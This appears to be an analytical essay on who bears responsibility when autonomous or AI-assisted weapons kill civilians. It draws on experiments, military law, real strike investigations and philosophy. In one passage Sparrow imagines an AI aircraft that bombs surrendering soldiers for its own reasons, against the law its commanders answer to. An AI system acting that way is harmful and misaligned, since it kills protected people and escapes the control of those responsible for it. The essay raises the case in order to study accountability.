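Time estimates and brain recordings are useful because people can't easily adjust them to look good. They can show that a situation changes how a group experiences its actions on average, but not whether a particular operator felt responsible on a particular day, since the average differences are about 50 milliseconds and individuals vary far more than that. They also can't show whether anyone was responsible, because a person may neglect a duty without feeling anything.

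The measures may not capture the feeling. Commanders' time estimates did not match what they said. Caspar and colleagues think the commanders said what they knew they should say, but the commanders may have been sincere, and the time estimates may have reflected only the physical side of acting. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* reports a similar mismatch, in which a good or bad outcome affected people's time estimates but not the control they said they had felt.

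The method also stops working when the result comes more than about four seconds after the action. It may be useful for studying an operator who presses a button and sees an explosion, but not a configurer who set a threshold the day before.

### Who follows bad advice

Whether people accept a machine's advice also depends on what they know about such machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI switched after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people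 overconfident in AI.

That may be true, but the study measured how often people switched their answers, whether or not the advice was right, and that doesn't show they relied on it too much. In the practice rounds people got only 53% right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly "undergone extensive testing". The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

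In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, this time looking at whether the advice was right. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

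This is some of the only direct evidence on automation bias in a military group, and it is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training made the difference. The public took the test in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and people who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues read as good trust calibration. But the cadets were trusting a description that, in this experiment, had nothing to do with whether the advice was right.

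Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is probably much too high. For the cadets, it is a share of 516 rounds, which is nearly every easy round in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). Those 516 rounds therefore seem to include the many in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

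### How many machines one person can watch

An operator who would check the machine's advice given time may have too many machines to check. Engineers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it as

machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1.

If a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and each check takes 15 seconds, the operator can check four other drones before she has to return to the first, so she can handle five. If more thorough checks take 45 seconds each, the same calculation gives 2.3, so she can handle only two.

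The formula overestimates how many drones one operator can supervise, because it assumes that they need attention one after another, when real alerts come at random. With five drones and 15-second checks, the operator is busy every second. Suppose she has only three drones, and each raises one alert at a random moment within 75 seconds. The chance that no two alerts come within 15 seconds of each other is (1 − 2 × 15/75)³, or about 22%. So 78% of the time, at least one alert comes before she has finished checking the previous one. If the weapon fires after eight seconds unless she stops it, it may fire before she has looked at the second target.

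One person can direct a swarm of 100 robots, but can't examine every target it picks. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Adams, Hamell and Walker, describes exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person commanded more than 100 unarmed ground and air robots in a mock town. Body sensors suggested that the commander was often overloaded, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions succeeded. The commander could manage that many robots by giving tasks to groups of them and leaving the details to the software. By the fan-out formula, someone who gave each of 100 robots a 15-second check would have to leave each one alone for about 25 minutes between checks.

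Software can also find targets faster than one person can review them. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its Avengers software, which scans video from drones and cameras, detects up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or one every 50 seconds. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 1,000 hours a week, which is work for about 25 full-time analysts. Whether people can review the targets therefore depends partly on how many people an army is willing to pay. The trend is towards fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit that used the Maven targeting software to match, with 20 people, the output of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison covers only output, not how carefully anyone checked each target.

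### Guilt at a distance

The best measurements of whether distance protects operators from the psychological harm of killing come from crews who fly armed drones by remote control. Chappelle and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, surveyed 1,084 of them and found that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was lower than the 10–18% usual among troops returning from deployment, but higher than the rate of under 1% in the operators' medical records, which suggests that some had avoided telling a doctor.

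Those figures are a poor measure of guilt. Post-traumatic stress is largely a reaction to danger, and a drone crew in Nevada is in no danger. Moral injury is damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It shows more in shame, sorrow and loss of trust than in flashbacks. An operator on the loop who fails to stop a bad shot could suffer severe moral injury and still screen negative for post-traumatic stress.

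Guilt may also lead people to refuse harmful orders. In the experiment by Tricoche and colleagues, people who felt worse about the shocks refused more of the orders to give them, and the link was stronger among cadets than among civilians. But they described their feelings afterwards, so it is unclear whether guilt led them to refuse or the people who refused were more sensitive to begin with.

No one has yet measured moral injury among operators of autonomous weapons, so there are only arguments about what to expect. The military analyst Paul Scharre has written that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if machines bore the burden of killing. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings also assumes that the machine comes between the person and the act, but worries that computer aids may weaken users' sense of moral agency and with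 it their accountability.

Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, disagrees. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, he argues that operators may become morally "enmeshed" with their weapons and feel responsible for what the weapons do. He borrows from the French philosopher Bruno Latour the idea that a person and a tool pursuing a goal form a single acting unit. Alexander points out that a Marine can't control a bullet once it has left the rifle, but still feels responsible for where it lands. Likewise, a company commander can't control each Marine on patrol, but feels responsible if one commits a crime. He thinks an operator could feel the same about an autonomous weapon that kills civilians.

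An operator of autonomous weapons is more like a commander than a Marine, because a Marine chooses whom to aim at. Commanders show that people can feel responsible for choices they did not make, and this comparison doesn't depend on Latour's theory. But a commander has trained with her Marines and may have to answer for them in court. An operator who first used her drones that morning might feel much less responsible.

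The shock experiments offer some indirect evidence both for and against Alexander's argument. People who gave orders to a machine felt more responsible than people who gave orders to a person, as Alexander would expect. But that machine followed its orders exactly. When the recipient of the order was free to do something else, commanders' felt responsibility fell to 42%, and an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets may be closer to that case. An experiment in which the machine selects whom to shock would test Alexander's argument more directly.

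## How law and military discipline assign blame among several people

Courts and armies judge people by what they did, what they knew and what their post required, regardless of how they felt at the time. Several bodies of law may apply to the same attack and can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose an army sends autonomous drones against supply trucks on a road, and the drones keep missing trucks covered with nets. The configurer, a sergeant, widens the target profile from "army truck" to "any large vehicle". He dismisses an on-screen warning that nobody has tested this profile on medical vehicles. The commander knows that ambulances from a clinic use the road about once every two hours, but all she learns about the change from her briefing is "profile updated". She approves a thirty-minute search. An operator launches a drone, which destroys an ambulance marked with a red crescent and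 kills the driver, a nurse and a patient.

### War crimes by one person

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can convict someone of intentionally directing an attack at medical vehicles that carry the protective emblem. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused meant to attack an ambulance. On a broader reading, it might be enough that the accused knew an ambulance would be attacked in the ordinary course of events, which ICC judges have interpreted as virtual certainty.

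Nobody here meant to hit an ambulance or could have been certain that one would be hit. Ambulances arrive at random, one every two hours on average, so the chance that at least one passes during a thirty-minute search is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. If the army repeats the search on twenty nights with the same settings, the chance rises above 99%. Someone who knowingly approves the profile for a whole campaign is therefore much closer to criminal knowledge than someone who approves it for one night, although a court would still have to connect that knowledge to a particular attack.

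Some courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so for attacks on civilians. A 22% chance of killing an ambulance crew is surely a serious risk, but neither person knew about it. The sergeant knew that the profile was untested but not that ambulances used the road, and the commander knew about the ambulances but not the profile. Criminal law doesn't add one person's knowledge to another's. The prosecutor would have a much better case if the commander had asked what "updated" meant and then ignored the answer.

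### Joint crimes and command responsibility

When people agree to commit a crime and divide up the work, a court can hold everyone who made an essential contribution responsible for the whole crime. If the sergeant and the commander had agreed to kill the enemy's wounded, it would be no defense that he only changed a setting or that she only gave an order.

But their actual plan was to stop supply trucks, which is lawful. Joint liability can combine what several people did, but it can't create an intent that none of them had. A charge of aiding a crime would fail for a similar reason, because the ICC requires the helper to act for the purpose of making the crime easier.

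Under command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, that she knew or should have known about it, and that she failed to take reasonable measures. "Should have known" is far easier to prove than intent. If she could have learned what the new profile did by asking one question, she arguably should have known.

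However, the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and the sergeant probably did not. The drone can't commit one either, and the legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro titled an article on the subject *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. If the sergeant works for a software unit in another command, or for the manufacturer, the commander may also lack effective control over him. The doctrine deals with commanders who tolerate criminals, but this commander had competent people who each did part of a dangerous job.

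### The state as a whole

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Someone suing the state would have to prove that its forces carried out the attack and that the attack broke one of the state's obligations, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but not which soldier was at fault. The state could not easily defend itself by arguing that one office knew about the clinic and another about the profile, since both offices belong to it. Dividing the tasks therefore protects the wrongdoer less here than under any of the other legal routes.

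Few courts will hear the case, though. The International Court of Justice needs both states' consent, and national courts usually refuse to judge what a foreign state's forces did in war. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. The two states settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability. The money came from public funds, and nobody on the ship had to contribute.

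### Military discipline

Discipline requires much less proof. American military law, for example, punishes people for dereliction of duty if they had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, on purpose or through neglect. A superior can impose lesser measures, such as a reprimand or removal from a post, without a trial.

The sergeant would be in trouble if a written rule required him to report untested profiles. If nobody had written such a rule, he could say that reporting the warning was not his job, and the commander could say that nobody had told her to ask. So when an army writes down the duties of each post, it largely decides who can be blamed for a later accident. The "responsibility lines" that Devitt would put in every directive would help. Military discipline doesn't apply to a civilian developer, who might at most lose a contract.

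Blame also depends on the kind of inquiry, because one that isn't looking for misconduct may well not find any. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the Army's investigators recommended no discipline. An official said they had been looking for facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have needed a different kind of investigation, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. Officers who had served at the port said that their superiors had ignored warnings about its weak defences. The lack of recommended discipline is therefore only weak evidence that there was no misconduct.

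### The captain answers for the ship

Navies have a simpler rule when several people contribute to a failure, which is to hold the commanding officer responsible. US Navy regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute" and say that delegating a task does not remove it. A captain who is asleep when the ship runs aground is still responsible. Superiors can remove a captain for loss of confidence without first working out which sailor made which mistake.

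The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, which killed ten sailors, shows how blame can be assigned among several people. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had ordered the bridge crew to move control of the ship's speed to a second console. A sailor mistakenly moved the steering there too, and the helmsman thought it had failed. Several of those on watch barely understood the consoles' touchscreens. Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did the chief petty officer who ran training on the consoles. The Navy had also removed the admiral in charge of the fleet. American civilian safety investigators mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, and the Navy later decided to bring back physical throttles.

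The tradition gives captains a strong reason to find problems early, and nobody can avoid blame by pointing to somebody else. It is fair because captains have a lot of power: they live on the ship, know the crew, and can refuse to sail with broken equipment, though they may suffer for refusing. The commander in the ambulance case had a drone with software that someone else had written and a setting that someone else had changed. Holding her responsible in the same way would be fair only if she also had the power to inspect the weapon and reject it.

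Navies don't apply the rule consistently either, since the captain of the Vincennes received no punishment while the captain of the Gettysburg lost his command. A criminal court can't convict someone just for being in charge. Because removing the captain is quick, an organisation may also be tempted to stop looking for what else went wrong.

### Heller, Bo and whose mistake it was

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in a 2023 article that even if nobody is criminally liable for the ambulance, that isn't a good reason to ban such weapons. Human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, he argued, and the law doesn't punish a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank, or one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In his view, autonomous weapons create a problem only if they leave a larger accountability gap than human soldiers already do. He expects the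 gap to be smaller, because he expects the machines to misidentify fewer targets.

Suppose, for illustration, that human crews wrongly hit ten civilian vehicles in 1,000 attacks, and prosecutors could convict someone for one of them. In the same number of attacks, autonomous drones wrongly hit four, and prosecutors could convict nobody. The share of wrongful attacks that go unpunished rises from 90% to 100%, but their number falls from nine to four. It would be odd to prefer the human crews for the sake of one conviction. If drones are so cheap that the army makes 3,000 attacks, however, twelve will be wrongful and all twelve will go unpunished. Heller's conclusion therefore depends on the number of attacks as well as their accuracy.

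In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply to Heller, Bo accepts that an accountability gap already exists but rejects the comparison between human and machine error rates. Armies publish too little about human targeting errors for anyone to know the human rate, and the machine's rate may not hold outside its test conditions. Bo's main objection is that the errors can't be divided into human ones and machine ones, because people and machines cause each other's errors.

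The ambulance attack is a good example of this. The sergeant widened the profile because the drone had missed trucks under nets, and the drone then attacked an ambulance. A statistician could count this as a machine error or a human one, and the choice would change the result of Heller's comparison. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a person's mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. The machine can also influence the person. Bo quotes an Israeli source who told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man.

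Bo expects more criminal cases to concern failures to intervene, since people will mostly supervise, and expects that prosecutors will have to rely on what risks a person could foresee rather than on what they intended. It is unclear whether an attack that results from a system's failure is the user's "act". The weapon reviewer or the programmer might be liable if they could have foreseen the harm. Bo mostly raises these as open questions, because no court had yet tried a war crime committed with such systems.

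Bo warns that courts may blame whoever was nearest to the machine, as happened to some pilots of automated aircraft. But a law that punishes failures to supervise is aimed at that same person. It would be fair only if courts also asked whether the supervisor had the time and information to do better, which the operator with eight seconds did not. Lowering the standard from intent to recklessness would also expose ordinary soldiers to prosecution for decisions made under fire, and governments may resist it for that reason.

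Heller is right that a gap in responsibility can't justify banning autonomous weapons if the gap exists without them. Bo is also right that the size of the gap is partly a choice, because law and military practice determine which mistakes count as accidents. Three American strikes show how large the gap can be when people choose the targets.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a government building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had taken. A US Special Forces commander on the ground authorised the strike without being able to see either building. The aircrew had taken off early for an emergency, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites, and their data link had failed.

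The crew had left their planned orbit because they thought someone had fired a missile at them. From their new position, the coordinates they had been given led their sensors to an empty field. They picked the nearest large building that matched the verbal description, which was the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its first orbit, its targeting system pointed at the correct building, but the crew trusted the description instead. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that the hospital was on the no-strike list.

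General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said the strike began at 2:08. Médecins Sans Frontières reached an officer at headquarters at 2:20, but staff there did not realise what was happening until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but did not name them. According to press reports, one officer was suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan, six people received letters of reprimand, seven received counselling and two had to retrain. Nobody faced criminal charges. The investigators found that some people had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the military said this was not a war crime because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed, as condolence rather than compensation.

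### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul's airport, a US drone killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The crew and analysts had followed his Toyota for about eight hours, thinking he was preparing another bombing. A strike commander approved the shot, and remote pilots fired the missile.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before launch, though Said thought only someone looking for the child would have noticed. He called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of law. He left discipline to the commanders. Two senior generals recommended that nobody be punished, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation in December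 2021.

The Pentagon said that the process had broken down and that no individual had been negligent. That is possible, but people had designed the process and were in charge of it. In a navy, a "breakdown in process" that killed ten people would have been a reason to remove the captain.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, cites unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described an accumulation of small decisions rather than one catastrophic one.

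The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and the main military database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the database used for targeting.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews normally take part in such a strike. In recent years specialists in preventing civilian harm had also routinely reviewed targets, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their number by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the civilian-harm specialists reviewed the school. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken the one remaining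 specialist about a week of nonstop work.

The role of AI is less clear. Central Command used the Maven targeting software, which cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, the American company that makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could both be true, because people can expect a check that nobody promised them. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies. The Tomahawk was still not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the target before launch.

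A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's account of the intelligence differs from Bloomberg's. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had acted on information about a senior commander at the site without properly verifying it. The US government rejects the findings.

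The mission concluded that "the US" had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. That may be enough to hold a state responsible, but a prosecutor would have to name a person who was aware of the risk. As in the ambulance problem, the relevant knowledge may have been split between people. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed but didn't choose targets, and the people who approved the target years later may never have seen the analyst's note.

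No sanctions have been made public. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon put a general from outside Central Command in charge of its formal investigation. WXXI News' *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) says investigators were to interview everyone from the planners to those who launched the missiles. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had still not released it by early December. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would have little force while the Pentagon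 calls the investigation ongoing.

Iran's vice president for legal affairs said the country has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries and is considering going to the ICC. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed the statement from Iranian state television in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). State immunity will probably be an obstacle in the national cases. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member of the ICC, so Iran would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction, which would also expose its own officials to prosecution.

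### What an investigator needs to find in the records

Investigators could reconstruct what happened at Kunduz almost minute by minute because people had talked over radios and telephones, which left records. In the ambulance case, the important events were a changed setting and a dismissed warning. Unless the software recorded them, the investigators would have only the sergeant's memory.

| Record | What it would settle about the ambulance |
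|---|---|
| Old and new settings, with the name, time and reason | Who widened the profile, and whether someone asked for it |
| Exact software version, with its test results | Whether another copy makes the same mistake, and what the tester had found |
| Alerts as they appeared, and the user's response | Whether the sergeant could have read the warning before it disappeared |
| Orders, briefings and any objections | What "profile updated" told the commander |
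| Maps, intelligence and no-strike lists in use, with their dates | Whether the clinic was in the system, and who could see it |
| Sensor data and the state of the radio link | What the drone detected, and whether anyone could have stopped it |

All of these need times from the same clock. If the configurer changed the profile a minute after the commander approved the mission, but his computer's clock runs two minutes behind hers, the records will show the change a minute before her approval. She will then seem to have approved the changed profile, even though he had not yet made the change.

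After an attack by a one-way drone without a radio, the only records left are those on the ground. They should include what people decided not to do, because a commander who rejected a wider profile the week before clearly understood the danger. Armies also need to keep the records where the people under investigation can't edit them.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology and the reputation of those who built and bought it. Elish found this pattern in accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts emphasized the operators'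 errors more than their misleading instruments.

The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the Patriot crews shot down the F-18 fits the idea well. The McCain collision fits partly, because the Navy court-martialed the captain over an accident that a confusing console helped cause, but also removed an admiral and changed the console.

The three strikes fit much less well. After Kunduz, the military spread the penalties over 16 people, up to a general, and the aircraft's targeting system turned out to have been right. After Kabul, nobody took the blame. No launch crew has become a scapegoat for Minab so far, and there is some risk of the reverse, that commanders could use talk of "over-reliance on AI" to make a decision to cut staff and hurry the planning look like a software problem. The people who made those cuts were far from the launch and would not normally appear in an account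 of who fired.

The difference may be due to who died. The Patriot crews and the McCain's captain were held responsible for the deaths of American or allied personnel, whose families and governments could press for someone to be punished. The families in Kabul and Minab have far less influence over the US military. Five cases can't establish this, and the Vincennes and the Gettysburg differ in other ways too. But the explanation suggests that Elish's idea is more useful for predicting who will be blamed, if someone must be, than whether anyone will be.

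### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

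Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly the month before.

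The conference received a set of elements that the experts had adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the elements require control and human judgment over these weapons and include measures on responsibility and accountability, according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The draft discussed in March stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). The convention's members had already accepted both ideas in a list of guiding principles in 2019. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs in the last days before adoption.

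The principle that humans remain responsible rules out blaming the drone for the ambulance, but it doesn't settle whether to blame the sergeant, the commander or the developer. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. If other governments read the text the same way, prosecutors will still have to prove that one person acted intentionally or recklessly.

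The scope is also narrow. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, covers only weapons that select and engage targets without intervention. That would include the drone that hit the ambulance but not the missiles that hit the school in Minab.

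## Whether sharing a decision leaves anyone morally responsible

Even if a court acquits everyone involved in an attack, somebody may still deserve blame, because courts need proof and can apply only existing law. Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with sufficiently autonomous weapons there might be nobody to blame, even if investigators knew every fact. Much of the later philosophy on the subject is a response to that argument.

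### Why there might be nobody to blame

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine knows they are surrendering and bombs them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or because it wants revenge for other robots. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime. The argument that they could not fairly charge anyone for the machine's attack has four premises.

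1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible, fairly, for the people it kills.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.

If all four are true and there is no better candidate, armies should not use such weapons.

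The requirement that someone be responsible comes from respect for the dead. Sparrow thinks that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A weapon is unethical if typically nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes, though not if this happens only in a rare accident. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides which passer-by a mine will kill.

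Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer has taken on that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares these programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do once the children have left home.

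The premise about commanders is the hardest to defend. He concedes that a commander who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is responsible for what it hits, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for the shells that land in the wrong place. But he argues that a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. Blaming the commander would then mean blaming her for the weapon's choice.

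Holding the machine responsible implies that punishing it could be appropriate, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Its suffering would have to matter so much that people would owe it compensation if they punished it and later found it was innocent. A machine like that would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too immature to bear the blame themselves. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would then risk punishing her for something she couldn't control. He thinks requiring human approval of each shot only postpones the problem, because battles are getting too fast for it and enemies will attack the radio links.

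Two things weaken this argument. It distinguishes a robot from a shell only by the robot's capacity to disobey, yet Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" disobey must remain "somewhat mysterious". A commander who knows that one attack in a hundred will go wrong seems to face the same decision whether the cause is the wind or a neural network. The comparison with child soldiers also suggests the opposite conclusion, since most people would strongly blame the adults who gave the children rifles.

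The argument also applies to fewer weapons than people often suppose. He says the autonomous weapons of his time are still like artillery. Nothing in the reports from Ukraine suggests that the drones there had reasons of their own, so even on his view, whoever ordered those attacks can be responsible for them.

### Limits set from above

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects the premises about both programmers and commanders. Armies already have subordinates whose actions nobody fully controls, and they narrow those subordinates' choices at each level of command. A government decides whether to fight, a general sets the rules of engagement, and a captain picks the area, so a private has few options left. Schulzke argues that if an autonomous weapon takes the private's place, its creators are responsible for what follows from its design, and its civilian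 and military superiors are responsible for what they allowed or failed to forbid.

A private, however, is also responsible for what he does within those limits. If he shoots a prisoner against orders, most of the blame is his, but a machine in his place can't be blamed. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame in that case.

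The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have a more practical objection, which is that blame in a hierarchy should rise with rank only if knowledge does too. With new software, a junior officer who has used it for months may understand its dangers far better than the general, and details tend to drop out of reports as they pass up the chain of command. Taddeo and Blanchard acknowledge that an army could fix this with better reporting, but until it does, some senior officers will be nominally responsible for risks that nobody explained to them.

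### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes only the premise about commanders and accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control. Under his strict test, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome happens if and only if they give it.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular truck. She did not control whether it bombed that truck, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another truck or none. But she did control whether there was a drone over the region that might bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and thinks control over it is enough for moral responsibility.

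Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The commander, unlike the killer, may have meant well, so Himmelreich adds a second case. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die. The leader has to answer for taking the risk, and perhaps apologise, even if she did nothing wrong. She is to blame only if she was reckless or negligent.

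Himmelreich has a good reply to the claim that commanders lack control, but it changes what they are responsible for. Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for each death, whereas Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for taking a risk. If responsibility requires control, and the commander did not control this bombing, then she is not responsible for it. Himmelreich accepts that conclusion. Other philosophers deny that responsibility requires control, because they think people can be responsible for how things turn out by luck, or for anything that can be traced back to an earlier choice.

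Responsibility for risks also tends to move up the chain of command. Suppose one attack in 1,000 kills civilians by mistake. A commander who orders ten attacks has about a 1% chance of causing such deaths. The minister who approves a programme of 2,000 attacks has an 86% chance and should expect two cases. The minister therefore cannot honestly blame these deaths on very bad luck, as a commander could.

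Himmelreich's argument doesn't cover overlapping decisions, because he assumes for simplicity that no two commanders are in charge of the same thing. Suppose instead that two officers can each order a launch, and each would have done so if the other had refused. The attack then happens whatever either of them does alone, so neither passes his test for control. His argument therefore doesn't show that either is responsible. It doesn't show that they are innocent either, because failing the test doesn't rule out control. He lists collective decisions among the questions he leaves open.

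### Accepting the blame beforehand

Taddeo and Blanchard agree with Sparrow that it is unfair to impose responsibility for effects nobody could predict, but in 2022 they proposed that people could accept it. Someone who designs or launches an autonomous weapon would make a "moral gambit", knowing that it may do something unforeseen, hoping that it won't, and agreeing in advance to take the blame if it does. This has to be voluntary, so no order or rank can impose it. The armed forces would have to give the person software that people can interpret, full records, and enough technical training to understand the danger.

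They allow this only for weapons that are not meant to kill. With a lethal weapon, the person would be gambling with other people's lives, which they consider unacceptable even when the targets are enemy soldiers. They therefore reach much the same conclusion as Sparrow about lethal weapons.

They classify weapons as lethal or non-lethal by purpose, so a weapon meant to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it sometimes kills. A drone sent against supply trucks could count as either, depending on whether the commander says she was aiming at the truck or the driver. It is also doubtful how voluntary a lieutenant's choice would be if she expects to be denied a promotion for refusing.

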